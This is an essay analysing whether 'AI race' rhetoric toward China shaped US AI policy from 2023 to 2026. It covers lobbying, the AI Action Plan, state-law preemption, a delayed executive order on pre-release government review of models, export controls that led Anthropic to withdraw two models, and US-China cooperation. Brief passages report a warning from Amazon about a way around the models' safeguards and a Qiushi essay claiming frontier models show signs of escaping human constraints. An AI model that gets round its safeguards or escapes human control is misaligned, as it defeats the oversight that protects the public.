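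Abiri sees a milder form of the Regulation Sacrifice in China. The government dropped a general licensing requirement from its 2023 draft rules, along with an unrealistic demand that AI output be true, because it wanted to support the industry. This is compatible with Sheehan's account, since the final rules were looser than the draft but still stricter than anything in the United States. But a government can want a successful AI industry for growth and jobs, without thinking about a race.

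Abiri's quotations show that powerful people use the argument, but not that it changed anyone's decision. Abiri thinks the idea survives because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who prefer simple stories. If he is right, those companies and politicians might have brought about much the same policy with a different slogan.

### Lobbying, ideology and money

Looking at what people wanted before they adopted the language of a race can help separate that language from the interests behind it. In 2018, four years before ChatGPT, Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing on privacy included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions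 in government funding. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. Transformer's main funder also supports work on AI risk, which gives the publication its own reasons to distrust the industry's case against regulation.

In 2025, OpenAI's president and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI. One of its aims was to oppose policies that would help China gain AI superiority. Andreessen Horowitz also paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would let China take the lead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but his stated objection was that it covered models based on their size and cost instead of their use. A year later he signed a lighter safety law, although the industry was still warning about China.

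Ideology explains some choices better than either money or race framing does. In July 2024, the Republican Party promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas". President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump was right, because the order had hampered American companies. R1 gave the administration a better argument for revoking the order but did not prompt the decision.

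Officials also use race language to justify both selling chips to China and withholding them, so the language cannot explain why they choose one policy over the other. Some members of the Biden administration saw AGI as the finish line, so they restricted China's access to chips. David Sacks thought winning meant having the world run on American technology, and preferred Chinese AI to run on American chips. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described the general method as "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

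Race framing may still make lobbying more effective, even if companies would want looser rules without it. A company that asked for looser rules to help defend the country would get more sympathy than one that asked for them to increase its profits. Google's change of policy on weapons is one possible example. In February 2025 it dropped a 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons, explaining that "democracies should lead" in a global competition. Google also had a commercial reason, since the Pentagon was buying more AI. But Google had made the pledge after employees revolted, and the language of competition gave it a more respectable reason to abandon that pledge.

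### The Action Plan and state laws

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", in July 2025. The opening line describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The administration promised to remove regulatory barriers, speed up data centre construction, buy more AI for the government and discourage state regulation.

Yet the plan includes research on how to understand and control AI systems, government testing of frontier models for national security risks, and stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Race framing did not prevent officials from including these measures. But they delay developers very little, so they are the kind of precaution one would expect officials to keep even in a race. The plan is weakest on compulsory requirements for developers. Race framing could explain that, but so could the Republican administration's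 dislike of regulation.

The attempts to override state laws are more informative, because different people made the decisions. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. House leaders later tried and failed to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* treats the order as part of the same policy as the administration's later measures.

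Supporters used the China argument each time. It succeeded in the House and with a president who already favoured deregulation, but not in the Senate, where many Republicans wanted states to be able to protect children, musicians and consumers. Its success seems to have depended mostly on what each audience already wanted.

### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

The clearest case of race language affecting a decision is from May 2026. After Anthropic's Mythos showed how well AI could find and exploit software flaws, officials drafted an executive order under which companies could let the government examine their most capable models before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, but the White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand. Trump told reporters that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody", and that he did not want to get in the way of that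 lead.

There are other explanations. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks, who had left his White House job in March, telephoned Trump that morning. Sacks warned that voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American companies and give China the lead. Another source said Trump simply "hates regulation". In Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026), some people familiar with the plans said several chief executives could not attend.

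In *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Kahn (2026) reports that Musk and Zuckerberg also called Trump. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they supported the order. All four were competing with the same Chinese developers, so the race does not explain why they disagreed. Their positions in the American market may explain it, since Anthropic and OpenAI were already limiting access to models with advanced hacking abilities and a review would have changed less for them.

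Even so, on the day Trump stopped a specific safety measure, he gave the lead over China as his reason. That is better evidence than a general speech about a race. It suggests that race language helped delay the order, probably along with Sacks's access and Trump's own dislike of rules.

Trump signed the order on 2 June, after a 12-day delay. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to the leaked draft. The main change cut the time for government access from up to 90 days to up to 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The other notable change added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials consulted.

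For a rough idea of what was at stake in the race, suppose that a review delayed a model's release by its full length while China kept advancing. It would use up this much of the American lead:

| Length of review | If the lead is 4 months | If the lead is 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 11% | 6% |
| 30 days | 25% | 12% |
| 90 days | 74% | 37% |

These are upper limits. A company can continue its research during a review, so the delay affects customers more than it affects work on the next model. The review period also comes before the company gives the model to other trusted partners, and companies may already spend some of that time on their own tests. But a 90-day delay would have hurt a company competing to sell its product, and the shorter period gives testers much less time to find dangerous abilities.

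The signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention China. It credits American leadership partly to the refusal to burden companies with regulation, and promises to strengthen "global AI dominance". The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. The director of the NSA uses a classified test to decide which models are capable enough to be covered. Appeals to American leadership had helped to delay and shorten this new safety measure, and Trump approved it in the same terms.

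### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government took much stronger action ten days later, on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to block foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government partly lifted the ban later in June, and Anthropic restored the models on 1 July after agreeing to more safeguards.

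*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the cause was apparently a warning from Amazon about a way around the models' safeguards. The administration was also on bad terms with Anthropic, so Transformer could not tell whether the motive was safety or a desire to hurt the company.

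Race framing explains this decision poorly if winning means speed, because the government deprived American companies of two of the country's best models for almost three weeks. Race framing explains it better if winning means keeping powerful technology away from foreigners, which is the purpose of export controls. But the order covered British and Canadian users as well as Chinese ones, and the official's complaint was about security flaws. Race language may have made export controls seem a natural tool without being the reason the government used them.

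Competition may have mattered more when the government reversed the decision. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain because similar capabilities were available elsewhere. A ban on one company's model does little for safety if customers can switch to another. Anthropic's extra safeguards would explain the reversal equally well, since they addressed the official complaint.

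The government's role continued to grow. OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen users of its new model, according to Ruwitch and Simon (2026) in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". In mid-October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered. While it remains secret, outsiders cannot check whether officials have weakened it to protect the US lead over China.

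Race language was common both in 2025, when federal policy loosened, and in mid-2026, when it tightened. Trump was still writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026 (quoted in Rendall et al.). Because race language stayed much the same, it cannot explain why policy changed direction. The arrival of models with serious hacking abilities is a better explanation. Race framing may still have weakened the new rules, as the shorter review period suggests.

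### The frontier AI bills

Three proposals in Congress would go further than the June order. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, and none had become law by early December.

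Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harmed other people through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, the measure that conflicts most directly with the idea of a race. Most of its provisions would take effect after 18 months.

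Members of Congress can evidently propose strict rules while their colleagues talk about a race. But bills are easy to propose, and what happens to these bills will be better evidence of whether race framing affects policy. If Congress removes the approval requirement and the limits on growth but keeps liability, fear of losing time will be a plausible reason. If it removes liability too, lobbying will be a better explanation, because liability costs companies money without necessarily delaying a release.

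### Cooperation with China

Race framing could damage international agreements more than domestic rules, because agreements depend on what each side expects from the other. In 2023, 28 countries including the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration. Abiri notes that its only binding commitment was to meet again, and he blames countries' fear that limits would restrain them more than their rivals. That fear is probably part of the reason, but even friendly governments often avoid binding promises on new technology.

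Some Chinese experts say race framing directly affects safety choices. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published the Action Plan. A Chinese participant told the group that the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a Beijing university, likewise thinks the "AI race" narrative worsens mistrust. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao sees AI safety as one of the few areas where the two countries could still work together.

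These first-hand accounts come from people who know the Chinese debate but also have an interest in encouraging the United States to tone down its rhetoric. The rhetoric also arrived together with export controls, sanctions and military tension over Taiwan. Losing access to American chips would have given Chinese officials reason for suspicion even if nobody in Washington had used the word "race".

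Rivals have also reached agreements while competing openly. In 1963, during the race to the Moon, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. In November 2024, two years after the United States restricted chip sales to China, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the real threat to AI safety is letting any other nation set the global standard. He was reportedly among the officials who wanted Trump to sign the May order, and the Wall Street Journal reported that he would lead the American side if official talks with China went ahead.

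Researchers have found it easier than governments to keep cooperating. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a meeting at Fudan University in March 2026, where members of the US-based Safe AI Forum and Chinese scholars compared their countries' rules for frontier AI. The two governments were not coordinating on regulation or enforcement. Joint research can give the governments shared terms and tests to use later, but it does not restrain anyone in the meantime.

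In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

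The essay is evidence that people in China can still discuss these dangers despite race talk. If Chinese leaders believe the warning, a promise by both countries to slow down becomes more plausible. But an article in a party journal doesn't set policy, and a country that is behind also benefits if its rival becomes more cautious. Limits on China's own most advanced models, or an offer to let foreigners verify them, would be more convincing.

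### If the race is real

People who believe in the race reply that the word is accurate, and that asking officials to avoid it would mean asking them to ignore the facts. They say American and Chinese companies are competing for customers, chips and researchers, both governments want to lead, and the gap between them is a matter of months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that a pause in American development would hand power "to adversaries who do not share our values".

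Calmer language can mislead too. American officials were slow to react to Huawei partly because they saw it as an ordinary company selling cheap equipment. If China were close to a decisive advance, an official who spoke only of "healthy competition" would leave the public unprepared. An experiment could not settle whether "race" is the right word, because the word could make people less careful and still be accurate.

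There is strong evidence that the United States and China are competing. Calling the competition a race also implies a finish line, a single winner and a large loss for the loser, and there is much less evidence for those. Unless an intelligence explosion makes a small lead permanent, a country that comes second this year can come first next year, as happens with companies in most industries. Officials could describe the situation accurately by saying how many months ahead the United States is, by which measure, and what it would lose by falling behind.

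Believing in a race does not commit anyone to deregulation either. Amodei believes that the United States must stay ahead, yet his company supported the government review that Sacks opposed because he thought it might help China. Sacks's position also depends on believing that review would slow companies down and that the lost time would matter more than the flaws it found. Whether or not they call the competition a race, officials can test both beliefs by recording how long each review takes and what it finds.
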